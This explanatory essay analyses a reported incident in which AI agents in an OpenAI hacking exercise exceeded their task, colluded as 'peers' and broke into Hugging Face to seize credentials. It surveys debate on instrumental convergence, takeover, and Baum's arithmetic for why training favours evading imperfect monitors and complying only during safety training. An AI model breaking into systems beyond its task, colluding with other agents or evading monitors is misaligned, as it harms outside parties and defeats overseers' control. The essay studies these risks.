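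Both decisions make sense if survival is only a means. An agent that still had a chance of passing protected that chance, and an agent that thought it had none gave up its run. But wanting to pass its own exercise can't explain why an agent with no hope of passing would spend its last effort on others with different exercises. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective". An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

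Confusion about the rules doesn't explain much either, because the instructions had clearly allowed only one method. Agents often noted that they were exceeding their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have been manipulative. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but none tried.

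The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents' motives are less certain than the scale of the attack, which is well established partly because the messages survive.

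### Was this what the theory predicted?

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the attack "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels at once than he had thought possible.

Two months later, in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticised using instrumental convergence to interpret the attack. Arepo groups the idea with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, few of which came true. Arepo argues that writers have defined convergence too vaguely for it to predict much, that the definition probably can't be repaired, and that even the most charitable interpretation is a poor guide to how AI behaves. Arepo wants a framework based more closely on observation, and worries that fear of an AI takeover may itself do harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic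 feeling.

The charge of vagueness is partly fair. If agents that protect themselves confirm the theory, and agents that sacrifice themselves also confirm it because survival is only a means, it is hard to see what would count against it. Someone using Bostrom's list in June to predict July's events would have been right about the interest in credentials and computer access. They would have been wrong about survival in many cases, and the list gave them no reason to expect altruism.

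But the theory is easier to test when applied to a particular agent whose goal and beliefs are known, as with the two programs and the power cut. It then predicts that the ExploitGym agents would have lost interest in Hugging Face if they had learned how OpenAI really scored them. That prediction could be false, and even if it were true, it wouldn't settle Thorstad's further question of whether agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Cotra is more alarmed than Thorstad. To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

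Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objected in 2026 to the picture of AI behind many of these predictions. He argued that models are psychologically much more complex than machines that pursue a single goal, though he doesn't conclude that they are safe. The transcripts support his point about complexity, since the agents showed loyalty, excitement and occasional scruples, none of which a pure code-collector would need. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew soon joined it. Their complicated motives didn't stop them from taking the same step, and the critic of DeepMind's post would say that this didn't require a single lasting goal.

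### What training rewarded

Other writers think the debate about goals distracts from how companies train their models. Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, complains that news coverage exaggerated the agents' independence and almost hid the people who had trained them. He quotes an OpenAI job advertisement that describes the intelligence it is building as "persistent" and "proactive", able to operate computers and collaborate with other agents, all of which was true of the attackers.

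Training could also have taught them to treat rules as obstacles. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that gets a reward for completing its mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let r be the reward, f the penalty and d the chance that the monitor catches a violation. If the agent succeeds with probability p when it obeys the rule and q when it breaks it, training favours breaking the rule whenever

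q × r − d × f > p × r.

Suppose the agent can't complete the task within the rules, but breaking them works half the time. Success earns 10 points, and the monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 20 points. Obeying the rules then earns nothing, while breaking them earns an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 3 points. The monitor would have to catch more than a quarter of violations for obedience to be better. Baum argues that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, so even that detection rate might not last. Separate safety training may not help much either if the agent learns to recognise it and obeys the rules only during that training.

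This explains how an agent could understand a rule perfectly and still work around it. It also makes it harder to tell habit from reasoning about goals. Training of this kind rewards whatever helps finish tasks, so it might produce agents that calculate what will help them or agents that repeat what used to help. The agent that weighed its experiment against its own result was evidently calculating. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no clear account of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful, which looks more like habit.

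### Seeking power without a workable plan

In *Misguided power-seeking*, Brad Taylor (2026) considers whether AI agents might seek power by habit, even when it can't get them anything. Taylor thinks the human-like characters that models take on, together with the rewards they get in training, could give them this tendency. In most stories about an AI takeover, by contrast, the machine seeks power because it has at least a fair chance of success.

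Taylor adds that models are very good at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a particular step would advance a larger plan. A model might therefore carry out dangerous steps perfectly in pursuit of a scheme that could never work. This could happen well before any model was capable of a realistic takeover, so he expects a period of danger that the usual forecasts leave out. He recommends more work on limiting what models can do, rather than what they want.

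Individual steps of a doomed plan can still do damage, even though the plan as a whole is much less dangerous than a sound one and gives people a useful warning. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace its credentials after an attack whose purpose was to learn about a scorer that OpenAI wasn't using.

The attack supports Taylor's point about judgement better than his point about motives. The agents broke into a company because they were wrong about a scorer, so they may have wanted access only as a means and misjudged what it would get them. To test this, researchers could rerun the exercises in a sealed network and tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the code. Agents that wanted access only as a means should then hand in their codes and stop. If they kept collecting passwords, that would support Taylor's point about motives.
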